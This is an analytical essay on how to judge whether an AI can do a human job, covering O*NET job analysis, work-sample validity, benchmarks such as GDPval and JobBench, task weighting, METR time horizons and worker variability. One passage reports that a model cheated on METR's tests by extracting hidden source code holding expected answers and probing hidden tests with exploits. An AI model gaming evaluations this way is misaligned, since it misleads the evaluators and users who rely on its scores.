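The best defence of market measures is that employers lose money when they misjudge an AI, whereas an expert who wrongly prefers an AI's insurance proposal loses nothing. An insurer that replaces good agents with a bad AI loses clients, and one that keeps its agents after AI has overtaken them may lose clients to cheaper rivals. Employers therefore have a reason to find out how well the AI works.

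Companies' results also reflect work that no benchmark includes. If an insurer's AI agent offends clients whose claims are late, or never warns colleagues about errors in the price list, the insurer will eventually see complaints, cancelled policies and refunds, even if nobody thought to test for either fault. Klarna's experience supports this part of the defence, because the company found a problem after deployment that its launch figures had not shown.

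A company's profits are weaker evidence that AI can replace its workers when customers pay for the AI's mistakes. If an AI agent sells a family too little flood cover, the family may not discover the error for fifteen years, and the insurer can collect premiums and stay profitable in the meantime.

What an employer's decision shows also depends on the prices it faced. At the branch where replacing an agent saves $55,000 a year before any loss of quality, the decision to replace shows only that the insurer expects to lose less than $55,000 worth of work a year, so the AI could be much worse than the person. At the branch where replacement would cost an extra $5,000 a year, keeping the agent shows only that the insurer doesn't think the AI is worth $5,000 a year more than the person. The strongest evidence would be an employer choosing the AI when the person would cost the same in total, particularly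 if it made the same choice again after several years of results.

Even employers who judge correctly may act late. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports research by the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs on how earlier technologies replaced workers. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, stayed roughly stable while the economy grew, then dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. Across 25 occupations that technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose.

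Companies put off painful changes while business was good and made them in each of those recessions because they had to save money, not because machines had suddenly improved. Briggs expects AI to follow the same pattern and estimates that it could eventually displace up to 9 percent of workers.

The low layoff rate of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI can't do people's jobs, and a wave of layoffs in the next recession would be weak evidence that AI had just become able to do them. If an AI matched insurance agents in 2027 but the next recession came in 2031, a criterion based on layoffs could date the achievement four years late. It could also date the achievement too early if the recession came before the AI was ready.

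## From sampled tasks to whole jobs

Job-equivalence definitions refer to whole jobs, but nobody can test an AI on everything an insurance agent does in a year. Evaluators instead choose some tasks for a benchmark, score the AI on them and treat the result as evidence about the rest. To do that well, they need to know what the job consists of and how much each part counts.

### How analysts describe a job

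Personnel psychologists call this work job analysis. An analyst might watch and interview several insurance agents, then list their tasks, such as calculating premiums and explaining exclusions to clients. The analyst then asks people who know the job how often agents do each task and how much it matters. Employers use the answers to write job descriptions, design training and decide what a hiring test should include. *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003) cites a 1988 estimate that large organisations spent between $150,000 and $4 million a year on job analysis.

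The US Department of Labor publishes job analyses for the whole American economy in a database called O*NET. Its *Task Statements* file contains 18,838 tasks, each belonging to one occupation. The companion file, *Task Ratings*, gives three ratings for the tasks of 911 occupations:

- Relevance is the percentage of respondents who say that the task is part of their job.
- Importance runs from 1 to 5.
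- Frequency has seven steps, including "more than monthly", "daily" and "several times daily".

A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67 percent and its average importance is at least 3. All other rated tasks are "supplemental".

The ratings usually come from people who do the job. When they are hard to find, as in new or very small occupations, the department asks experts instead. O*NET's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018) requires these experts to have at least five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor in the occupation.

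None of the three ratings measures how long a task takes. An insurance agent may answer short emails several times a day and spend two full weeks a year reviewing one large commercial account. The emails get a much higher frequency rating, though they may take less time over the year. Anyone who wants to weight tasks by working hours needs another source of data for the hours.

The list of tasks can also be incomplete, so O*NET lets workers suggest tasks they think are missing. The sociologist Michael Handel found the project's documentation somewhat fragmented, with notable gaps, so outsiders can't always check how O*NET arrived at its scores.

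### How far people agree about what a job involves

Dierdorff and Wilson combined 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies of job analysis. Interrater reliability averaged 0.77 for specific tasks, such as recommending a medication schedule to a patient, and 0.61 for general activities, such as supervising others. For specific tasks, raters were most consistent about importance (0.77), followed by frequency (0.70) and time spent (0.67).

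These figures are higher than the 0.52 or 0.65 for supervisors' ratings of employees, but they come from studies with very different numbers of raters and questions. When Dierdorff and Wilson adjusted every result for tasks to five raters and 100 questions, the average reliability fell to 0.31. With 25 raters it was 0.57. With five raters, reliability was 0.76 for trained analysts and 0.39 for people who held the job, although the figure for analysts rests on only ten estimates.

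Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in the work. If one insurance agent mostly visits farms and another mostly sells car insurance to students, they should describe their work differently. Suppose half the agents spend 60 percent of their time on farm visits and the other half spend none. An evaluator who uses the average, 30 percent, to weight an AI's scores is comparing the AI with a job that none of the agents does.

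Agreement also doesn't prove that the ratings are right, because agents can share a bias, as supervisors can. For example, the agents might all consider paperwork unimportant because missing paperwork causes trouble only at head office.

### What work sample tests predict

Of the tests used in personnel psychology, the work sample test is the most like an occupational benchmark. *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005) defines it as a test in which applicants perform selected tasks that are physically or psychologically similar to those of the job. For example, an applicant for a mechanic's job might have to find and repair an engine fault. Experts in the occupation help design the scoring.

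For two decades, the usual figure for the correlation between work samples and supervisors' ratings was 0.54, from a 1984 review that did not list the studies it used. Roth, Bobko and McFarland left out studies with faults that inflate the correlation. Some of these studies had compared only the best and worst thirds of workers. In others, the person who rated job performance had also run the test or knew the worker's score, and six such results averaged 0.69. Without these studies, the correlation was 0.26, or 0.33 after correction for unreliable measures of job performance.

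In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also report a correlation of 0.33 between test scores and job performance in their revised ranking of hiring methods. If scores follow a bell curve, the worker who does better on the test also does better on the job in about 61 percent of pairs. The correlation varies between settings, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

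One likely reason the figure is so modest is that almost all the studies tested people who already had the job, which narrows the differences between them. Another is that a few hours of selected tasks leave out much of what workers do in a year. Supervisor bias is probably not the main reason, because Roth and colleagues found nearly the same correlation when the criterion was an objective measure.

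The figure of 0.33 describes how closely differences in people's test scores match differences in the same people's performance at work. It does not mean that an AI with a high benchmark score has a one in three chance of doing the job well, or that it can do a third of the job. Nor does it show what score is high enough.

It also depends on the abilities people have in common. Everyone who takes the mechanic's test can remember what a customer said that morning and notice smoke coming from the next car. These abilities barely affect the correlation between test scores and job performance because people differ so little in them, but a mechanic who lacked them could not do the job. An AI could repair the test engine perfectly and still lack one of them.

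A study of AI models ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 could produce a correlation much higher than 0.33 simply because the models differ so much. That correlation would show that benchmarks can separate strong models from weak ones, but not whether any model could do the job.

Research on hiring offers some support for occupational benchmarks. Psychologists distinguish a sample of the work itself from a sign, such as a reasoning test, which measures a general quality that the work may require. Sackett and colleagues found that measures specific to a job tended to predict performance best. Structured interviews had the highest correlation with performance, at 0.42, followed by job knowledge tests at 0.40. Work samples predicted performance only slightly better than general cognitive ability, which had a correlation of 0.31, though newer data put it at 0.23. The argument for samples is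 probably even stronger for an AI, because its abilities may not be correlated with each other as people's are.

### How much of the work GDPval samples

Patwardhan and colleagues compared the 220 tasks in GDPval's public set, five for each of its 44 occupations, with three lists from O*NET:

| List | Entries that GDPval's public tasks touch | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational tasks | 208 of 1,470 | 14.15% |
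| General work activities | 26 of 41 | 63.4% |
| Skills | 25 of 35 | 71.4% |

The 1,470 tasks are presumably those of the 44 occupations, since the whole database has more than twelve times as many. The share rises with broader categories, because a single insurance proposal can count towards "analysing data" for every occupation. A claim that a benchmark covers most of the work people do therefore means little without the list of categories used to measure coverage.

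Testing only 14 percent of the tasks can be acceptable. Pollsters predict elections by questioning a tiny share of voters, chosen to resemble the rest. But five tasks are very few, even if evaluators choose them at random. If handling disputed claims takes 5 percent of an insurance agent's time, the chance that five randomly chosen pieces of work include no disputed claim is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent.

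GDPval's tasks are also not a random sample. Professionals wrote them, and OpenAI excluded physical work and tasks that need proprietary software, personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Experts gave the public tasks an average of 4.5 out of 5 for how well they represented the occupation. This suggests that each task is typical of the occupation, but not that the tasks together cover it. For example, a set of five typical insurance proposals would include no disputed claims.

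The choice of occupations also depended on what a computer can do. In each of nine large sectors of the economy, Patwardhan and colleagues took the five occupations with the highest total pay among those that were mostly digital. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60 percent of the total by weight, so up to 40 percent could be work that the benchmark excludes. They calculated each task's weight from its ratings before converting it to a share of the occupation's total:

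weight = (frequency ÷ 7 + importance ÷ 5 + relevance ÷ 100) ÷ 3

Suppose agents send renewal reminders several times a day (step 6 on the frequency scale) and rate this task 3 for importance and 95 percent for relevance. Its weight is 0.80. They handle disputed claims only a few times a year (step 2) but rate that task 5 for importance and 90 percent for relevance, which gives it a weight of 0.73. The reminders therefore count for more than the agents' most important task. OpenAI used these weights to select occupations, not to score models, but an evaluator who used them for scoring would be applying the same trade-off between frequency and importance to every job.

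Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. That pay covers their whole jobs, including the parts that GDPval does not sample, so winning most of the comparisons does not show that a model can do $3 trillion worth of work.

A job also involves deciding what needs doing. Clients rarely tell an insurance agent where in the documents to find the answer. Experts rated 89 percent of the public tasks as well specified, which makes them fair tests but leaves the model less to work out for itself. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 percent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

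### What other benchmarks cover

Most benchmarks sample a narrower range of work than GDPval. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They had an AI model match a sample of 10,288 tasks to a classification of work based on 1,016 American occupations. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90 percent of the time.

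The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, mainly programming, which accounts for 7.6 percent of American employment. Other fields received very little attention even though people do most of the work on computers:

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
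| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues think convenience explains much of this pattern, since programming tasks are easy to describe and a computer can check the results. They also point out that software can do work in many other fields, which is a reason to test programming heavily. For example, an AI that writes good programs might automate an insurer's billing. But its programming score would not show whether it knows what the insurer is allowed to charge.

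Average benchmark scores used to measure AGI describe the work that is easiest to grade. If AI also improves fastest at this work, because developers can train it on automatic checks, the averages will overstate its progress at jobs in general. Legal advice and management are harder to check, for the same reasons that human performance in them is hard to measure.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) based the 130 tasks in *JobBench*, which span 35 occupations, on the duties that workers most wanted to delegate. They used a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated each duty of their own occupation by how much they would like an AI to do it. Reporters, for example, wanted help checking facts against source documents, so one task requires the AI to compare several years of water-quality data and identify communities at risk. GDPval's task for reporters is to edit an article from sources that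 someone has already collected.

Choosing tasks that workers want to hand over is sensible for an AI assistant, and Li and colleagues say they want to help workers, not replace them. But it would be a poor way to sample a job for a job-equivalence definition. An insurance agent may be happy to give up data entry but want to keep advising families, and a benchmark built on those preferences would leave out the advice. Li and colleagues also ran several AI agents on each draft task and kept the task only if, between them, the agents had met more than 90 percent of its scoring requirements. This removes impossible or badly written tasks, but also any duty that no current AI can do.

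### Averaging the duties

An evaluator who has scored an AI on a sample of tasks still needs a rule for combining the scores into a verdict on the job. Suppose an insurance agent has five duties, and the evaluator can measure the AI's performance on each as a ratio to a human's. A ratio of 1.4 means the AI does 40 percent better than the human, and 0.3 means 70 percent worse.

| Duty | AI compared with human | Weight by time | Weight by importance |
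|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing quotes and proposals | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Answering routine questions | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Checking policies for errors | 1.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Advising clients on cover | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Handling disputed claims | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The simplest rule is to multiply each ratio by its weight and add the results. With weights based on time, the AI beats the human:

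0.35 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.20 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.16

With weights based on importance, it loses:

0.15 × 1.4 + 0.15 × 1.2 + 0.20 × 1.1 + 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.88

The AI and its work are the same in both calculations. If the other four duties keep their relative time weights, the AI fails when disputed claims receive more than about 23 percent of the total weight. Two experienced agents could easily disagree about whether disputed claims deserve 15 or 30 percent.

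Weighting tasks by their O*NET importance ratings would not resolve this, because the scale limits how much any one task can count. Core tasks are all rated between 3 and 5, so in a job with 20 of them, one task can get at most 5 ÷ (5 + 19 × 3), or about 8 percent, of the weight. An AI that averaged 1.2 on the other 19 tasks would then score about 1.10 overall even if it could not do the most important task at all. The result also depends on how the analyst divides the job into tasks. Splitting proposals into four tasks while leaving disputed claims as one would give proposals up to four times as much influence.

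Personnel psychologists have disputed Dunnette's advice to study the parts of job success separately instead of combining them into a composite criterion. In 1971 Frank Schmidt and Leon Kaplan argued that the choice between the two depends on the purpose. An employer who has to choose one applicant must weigh strengths against weaknesses, and a composite makes that judgement explicit. A researcher who wants to understand performance learns more from separate measures.

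Their distinction works well for the five duties. An insurer has to make a single decision about whether to buy the AI, and it can choose weights that reflect its own costs. A public claim that the AI matches insurance agents isn't tied to one insurer's decision, and different insurers would choose different weights. Reporting all five ratios would let each insurer work out its own answer and see the 0.3, which can't be seen in an overall score of 1.16.

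### Requiring every duty to pass

An evaluator could avoid choosing weights by requiring the AI to match the human on every duty. The AI in the example would then fail because it falls short on both advice and disputed claims.

This rule suits duties that can ruin the rest of the work. The economist Michael Kremer described a similar kind of production in 1993 in his O-ring theory, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In his model, the value of a product depends on the quality of each step multiplied together, so a bad step lowers the value of all the good ones. If the five duties worked this way and each counted once, the AI's output compared with the human's would be:

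1.4 × 1.2 × 1.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.50

The AI would produce half as much value as the human, despite being better at three of the five duties. In a stricter model, where the worst step limits the whole product, the ratio would be 0.3.

Multiplication makes sense to the extent that the value of one duty depends on how well another is done. A policy is worth little to a family if the insurer mishandles its claim, however good the proposal was, so proposals and claims are partly steps in the same product. But a correct answer to one client's question keeps its value when another client's claim goes wrong, so adding makes more sense for these two duties. Most jobs probably contain both kinds of relationship between duties.

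A serious weakness of the every-duty rule is that most human workers would fail it too. If a worker had an independent, even chance of being above average at each of five duties, only about 3 percent of workers would be above average at all five (0.5⁵). The share would be higher in practice, because people who are good at one part of a job tend to be good at the others, but it would still be a minority. Because of measurement error, an AI exactly as good as the human on every duty would also appear worse on about half of them, and the more duties the evaluator tested, the less likely it would be to pass them all.

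A minimum standard for each duty avoids much of this problem. If the insurer requires at least 80 percent of human performance on every duty, the AI passes on advice, where it scores 0.9, but fails on disputed claims, where it scores 0.3. The evaluator can then average the scores of any AI that meets all the minimums. Someone has to choose the 80 percent, but the insurer probably finds it easier to say what it would refuse to accept than exactly how much each duty is worth.

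JobBench combines both rules within a single task. Each task has about 36 yes-or-no requirements on average, which its designers grouped into chains of reasoning. An AI gets credit for a chain only if it meets every requirement in it, so it can't get credit for a correct conclusion based on the wrong figure. If an AI independently meets each of four requirements 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole chain only 66 percent of the time. The task score is a weighted average over the chains, so a good score can still include a failed chain that would make the report unusable. The highest score Li and colleagues reported on the harder half of the tasks was 45.9 percent, for Claude Opus 4.7. If they had required every chain to pass, that score would have been the same or lower.

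### What "most" means in "most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's Charter seems to avoid the every-duty rule by requiring AI to outperform humans at only "most" economically valuable work. But it doesn't specify whether that means most tasks or most jobs.

Suppose every job in the economy had five duties with the same ratios and weights as the insurance agent's. The AI would outperform people at three duties, which take up 80 percent of working time but carry only 50 percent of the weight by importance. It would therefore outperform people at most of the work if duties were weighted by time, but not if they were weighted by importance. An evaluator who counted whole jobs and required the AI to pass every duty would find that it outperformed people at no job in the economy, while one who first averaged each job's duties by time would find that it outperformed people at every job.

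One economic argument for counting tasks is that employers can divide jobs up. The insurer could use the AI for quotes, routine questions and policy checks, and keep people for advice and disputed claims. Those last two duties take 20 percent of an agent's time, so the insurer would need only a fifth of its agents to serve the same number of clients, even though the AI could not do any agent's whole job.

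## Best performance, usual performance and change over time

An insurer that replaces four-fifths of its agents with an AI assumes that the AI will prepare quotes and check policies as well in an ordinary week as it did in the test. The same assumption about people is often wrong. Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, which is what someone achieves over a short time while trying hard and knowing that others are watching, from typical performance, which is what the same person does day after day.

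### What people do when nobody is watching

The distinction began with hiring tests. The psychologist Lee Cronbach wrote that some of these tests investigate "not what the person can do but what he does" (quoted in Klehe and Latham, 2008, *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*). In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli applied the distinction to job performance. They set three conditions for maximum performance: people know that someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the period is short enough for them to stay focused.

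They used checkout scanners to record how fast supermarket cashiers worked on ordinary days, and compared this with each cashier's speed on a short timed test. The correlation was well below 0.5 among both new and experienced cashiers, so the fastest cashiers in the test were often not the fastest on ordinary days. In a 2012 meta-analysis, the average correlation between typical and maximum performance was 0.42. At that correlation, if scores follow a bell curve, the better of two workers in a test is also better in everyday work about 64 percent of the time.

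Some of that gap may come from how performance was measured. Klehe and Latham quote Sackett's later complaint that field studies seldom measured both kinds of performance in the same way, in the same detail and at the same time.

The laboratory experiment in Klehe and Anderson's *Working Hard and Working Smart* avoided most of these faults. Each of the 138 students spent 90 minutes alone looking up prices on the websites of two computer retailers. About halfway through, the experimenter came in and watched for five minutes.

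| | Before | While watched | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |

The students' search methods did not improve while the experimenter watched, so the extra output came mainly from effort. The students' ranking by output changed less than rankings did in the meta-analysis. Watched and unwatched output correlated 0.65 for the first unwatched period and 0.49 for the second, or about 0.90 and 0.72 after correction for inconsistency within each period. But five minutes of watching can't represent a year in an office, and eight other students had already left because they found the task too tiring or too dull.

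Scores on a knowledge test correlated 0.50 with watched output, but only 0.33 and 0.25 with unwatched output. An employer who hires based on a short, supervised test therefore selects mainly for ability, while everyday output also depends on whether people sustain their effort.

### How evaluations bring out an AI's best

Most AI evaluations resemble the five watched minutes more than the rest of the session. The AI gets complete instructions, often runs at a high effort setting, and stops after one piece of work. Sometimes evaluators also let it try several times and count only the best result.

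GDPval puts everything the model needs into the request, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 percent of their length. The cuts removed context, advice on how to approach the task and detailed formatting instructions, and the model struggled in particular to work out the context for itself. The experiment used an earlier version of the tasks, so its win rates can't be compared with the launch scores. It also doesn't show how much worse a person new to the task would have done with the shorter requests. But an insurance agent's manager is more likely to send a short request, such as "can you sort out the Hendersons' renewal?", than a full page of instructions.

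Effort settings determine how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Patwardhan and colleagues ran GPT-5 and an older model, o3, at low, medium and high effort. Higher effort gave better results, but it also costs more. An insurer that buys an AI based on its high-effort scores may well run it at a lower setting for thousands of routine emails.

The prompt that raised GPT-5's win rate by five points was close to what Sackett and colleagues meant by an instruction to do one's best. It included the words "Take your time, be thorough" and required the model to turn each document into images and look at them before submitting. GPT-5 could already check its work this way, but only 15 percent of agents did so without the prompt, compared with 97 percent with it. The rate of egregious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86 to 64 percent.

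Patwardhan and colleagues also had GPT-5 attempt a task four times and used another GPT-5 to choose the best attempt. This can help a great deal if the judge is good. Suppose an AI writes an acceptable insurance proposal 40 percent of the time, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of four is acceptable is 87 percent (1 − 0.6⁴). The insurer would get an acceptable proposal 87 percent of the time if the judge always recognised one, but only 40 percent of the time if the judge chose at random.

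These methods are all legitimate. If the insurer uses the same prompt, effort setting and four attempts every day, the results show the AI's typical performance, at roughly four times the cost of a single attempt. The evaluation overstates typical performance only when the insurer works under less favourable conditions.

### How long a task an AI can finish

METR has the best-known measure of how an AI's reliability falls as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length at which an AI is expected to succeed at a given rate. Task length is the time a human expert takes, regardless of how long the AI runs. The 228 tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs each AI six times per task and fits a curve to all the results, not just the best attempt.

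The original version of the curve has a simple form:

log odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(human time)

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, so they are zero when the success rate is 50 percent. They fall by *b* each time the human time doubles. METR's 80 percent horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 80 percent success.

For GPT-6 Astra, Huxiu gives a horizon of 12 hours at 50 percent reliability and 70 minutes at 80 percent. These figures come from a commentary, so they deserve more caution than METR's own. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR's public chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. Huxiu's figures still illustrate how much the horizon depends on the required success rate. If the curve has the form above, the two horizons determine its slope,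 and we can extrapolate to higher success rates.

| Success rate required | Longest task, by human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | About 18 minutes |
| 95% | About 5 minutes |
| 99% | About 20 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and the final one should not be taken literally. METR publishes no 99 percent horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and one faulty task could change the result. Nguyen and Fithian give another reason for doubt. They fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data on 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Success rates barely change over that range, so a slight change in the data could move a 90 or 95 percent horizon from one end to the other.

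Even the 50 percent time horizons depend on analysts' choices. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are "getting harder to measure".

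### Why a job needs more than 50 percent

A horizon of 12 hours at 50 percent means that about half of the 12-hour assignments fail. This can still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues found that a GDPval task took an expert 404 minutes on average, and that checking a model's version took 109. Suppose an expert checks the AI's work and redoes it if it isn't good enough. Leaving aside the few minutes the AI takes:

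expected time = 109 + (1 − success rate) × 404

At a success rate of 50 percent, the expert spends 311 minutes per task instead of 404. The arrangement saves time if the AI succeeds on more than 27 percent of tasks (109 ÷ 404). But even if the AI hardly ever fails, the expert still spends at least 109 minutes on every task. To take over the job, the AI has to be reliable enough that the insurer no longer needs to check every proposal. At a success rate of 80 percent, an insurer that stopped checking would send one client in five a bad proposal.

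The requirement gets stricter when each step of the work depends on the one before. To renew the cover of a building firm, an agent might collect the payroll, classify each worker's trade, look up the rates, calculate the premium and so on. Suppose there are 20 such steps, the AI gets each right 95 percent of the time, mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the result:

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

The AI completes the renewal correctly 36 percent of the time. To reach 95 percent overall, it would have to get each step right 99.7 percent of the time.

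People would do badly by this standard too, but offices manage because someone usually notices a mistake before it reaches the client. If the AI or a colleague fixes four out of five mistakes, the failure rate per step falls from 5 to 1 percent, and the AI completes 82 percent of renewals. Noticing one's own errors can therefore matter more than the error rate.

The calculation also assumes that failures are random, but METR found that they are only partly random. It estimated GPT-5's 50 percent horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts won't help with renewals the AI always gets wrong, but the insurer can give those to a person if it can identify them in advance.

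### Whether an AI without motives can have a bad week

Much of the difference between people's best and usual work comes from motivation, so one might expect an AI's best and usual work to be the same. A model doesn't get bored after an hour of looking up prices or start browsing other websites when the experimenter leaves. If so, a test of an AI's best performance also measures its usual performance, and this part of the criterion problem doesn't apply to AI.

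If that were true, tests would often underrate AI compared with people. The students found 0.87 prices a minute while watched and 0.65 or 0.70 alone. An AI that found 0.78 a minute whether or not anyone was watching would find fewer prices than the students while they were watched, but more than them for the rest of the session.

But an AI's performance can fall for reasons unrelated to boredom, such as the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 when it was run with different software. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the lower score came at the maximum effort setting, so too little effort can't explain it. An insurer that runs a model with less helpful software than the evaluator used shouldn't expect the same results.

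An evaluator can find out how much each of the office's conditions lowers performance by adding them to the test one at a time. Suppose an AI prepares 90 acceptable proposals out of 100 in a test but only 70 in the insurer's office. The evaluator repeats the test with the office's short emails in place of full instructions, and the AI prepares 80. With the office's cheaper, lower-effort setting as well, it prepares 73. When the same requests also arrive in the middle of a month of continuous work, it prepares 70. The three conditions account for the whole difference, so none of it needs to be attributed to a motive. The effect measured for each condition might change if the evaluator added them in another order, because a short email may do more harm at low effort than at high.

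When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR said its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. It thinks such behaviour depends partly on the model's propensities and partly on the prompts.

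A model that can solve a problem honestly may take a shortcut when one is available, and the shortcuts in an office differ from those in a test. Whether or not this propensity is a motive, it means that what a model does can differ from what it can do. The objection is right that AI doesn't slack off as people do, but one good test result still may not predict a model's performance over an ordinary month of work.

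### When the order of workers changes

Even an accurate measure of someone's usual work can go out of date. In 1960 Edwin Ghiselli and Mason Haire, who had studied new taxi drivers, argued that criteria are dynamic. The drivers who collected the most in fares at first were not reliably the top earners later, and tests that predicted early takings could fail to predict later ones. Cascio (2001) lists both this dynamism and the difference between typical and maximum performance as properties of criterion measures.

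Gerald Barrett, Marilyn Caldwell and Ralph Alexander replied in 1985 that measurement error could explain much of the apparent change. Suppose an insurer's weekly sales figures have a reliability of 0.6. Even if the agents' true order never changes, the figures for any two weeks will correlate at only 0.6, and a manager who sees agents moving up and down the list may think their performance has changed.

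Error of this kind affects every pair of weeks equally, so researchers can test the explanation. If neighbouring weeks correlate 0.6 but weeks six months apart correlate only 0.3, constant error can't explain the drop. The correlation between true performance at the two times would be 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5. In 1990 Diana Deadrick and Robert Madigan found a pattern like this among sewing machine operators, whose results became less closely correlated as the interval grew. Barrett and colleagues were right that some of the movement is noise, but constant error doesn't explain a steady decline in the correlations.

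### Models that change and jobs that change around them

Unlike a human worker, an AI model that its developer leaves unchanged doesn't age, lose interest or gradually forget its training, so the ranking of two such models on a fixed set of tasks should stay the same apart from chance. But employers seldom keep a model for long. METR's log shows that it added five successive models in the GPT-5 series, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, in about eight months. The insurance company waited two years to see how its recruits turned out. If it studied an AI model for that long, it would finish long after it had stopped using the model.

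A model that stays the same also doesn't learn the job the way a recruit does. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand for keeping track of unfamiliar games, but didn't carry it over from one task to the next. Suppose a new insurance agent starts at 60 percent of an experienced agent's standard, gains 5 points a month and levels off at 100, while an AI stays at 80. The AI is 20 points ahead in the first month, but the agent catches up in the fifth and averages 85 over the year. The AI would therefore score higher on a first-day test, and the agent would score higher in a one-year trial.

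METR's time horizons are closer to the one-day test, because the people whose completion times set the task lengths were new to each project. METR compares these people to new hires or freelancers, and says that someone who knew the project would probably finish sooner. A task that counts as 70 minutes might take an experienced colleague 20 minutes.

The insurer can make up for some of this by giving the AI notes on each client and on its past mistakes, or by switching to a better model. The AI in the agent's position may then improve every few months even though no single model learns anything. An evaluator has to say whether the claim is about a single model or about the AI in that position as models are replaced. A verdict on one model doesn't transfer to its successor, which may be better at proposals and worse at asking permission, as GPT-6.1 Astra was.

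Meanwhile the job changes as well. In the earlier example, an AI scored 1.16 times as well as a human insurance agent when its five duties were weighted by time. Suppose the insurer gives the AI the three duties it does best and keeps people for advice and disputed claims. An insurance agent is now someone who does only those two things, for which the AI's ratios were 0.9 and 0.3. With the same relative weights:

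(0.15 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3) ÷ 0.20 = 0.75

The AI outperformed insurance agents until the insurer removed everything the AI was good at from the job. The same AI now performs 25% worse than the agents do.

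## Which human worker the AI is compared with

In the insurance example, a ratio of 1.16 meant that the AI did 16 percent better than "a human agent", as if all agents worked equally well. Workers in the same job often differ by far more than 16 percent. Aguilera Briones lists "which humans" among the hidden parameters of AGI definitions. The choice of humans can reverse the verdict on an AI even when everyone agrees on how to measure the work.

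### How much workers in one job differ

In *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) calculated the standard deviation of workers' output as a percentage of average output. In jobs other than sales, it was about 19 percent for simple work, 32 percent for work of medium complexity and 48 percent for complex work. The figures for sales jobs were considerably larger. Hunter and colleagues corrected for measurement error and for the narrower range of people who get hired, so output may vary somewhat less among the people actually in a job.

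If output follows a bell curve, a worker at the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the average:

90th-percentile output ÷ average output = 1 + 1.28 × standard deviation as a share of the average

The table shows the results of this formula for the three kinds of job. The last column shows where an AI that produces 30 percent more than the average worker would rank among the people in each kind of job.

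| Complexity of the job | 10th-percentile worker | 90th-percentile worker | Rank of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.76 times the average | 1.24 times | 94th percentile |
| Medium | 0.59 times | 1.41 times | 83rd percentile |
| High | 0.39 times | 1.61 times | 73rd percentile |

The AI beats the average worker in all three jobs, but beats the 90th-percentile worker only in the simplest one. Someone who applies OpenAI's Charter could compare the AI with either worker, because the Charter says only "humans".

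The choice of worker also changes when an AI reaches the standard. If the AI's output grows each month by 2 percent of the human average, it will pass the average worker in a job of medium complexity about 20 months before it passes the 90th-percentile worker. In a complex job, the gap is about 30 months.

### Whether a few workers produce most of the output

The bell curve can't be exactly right for complex jobs, because a standard deviation of 48 percent of mean output implies that about one worker in fifty has negative output.

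O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued that it is badly wrong to assume individual performance follows a bell curve. They examined 198 samples totaling 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and concluded that output follows a power law, in which a few people produce a very large share of the total. Their largest study counted the articles that 490,185 researchers had published in the top five journals of their fields. A power law fitted better than a bell curve in all 54 fields.

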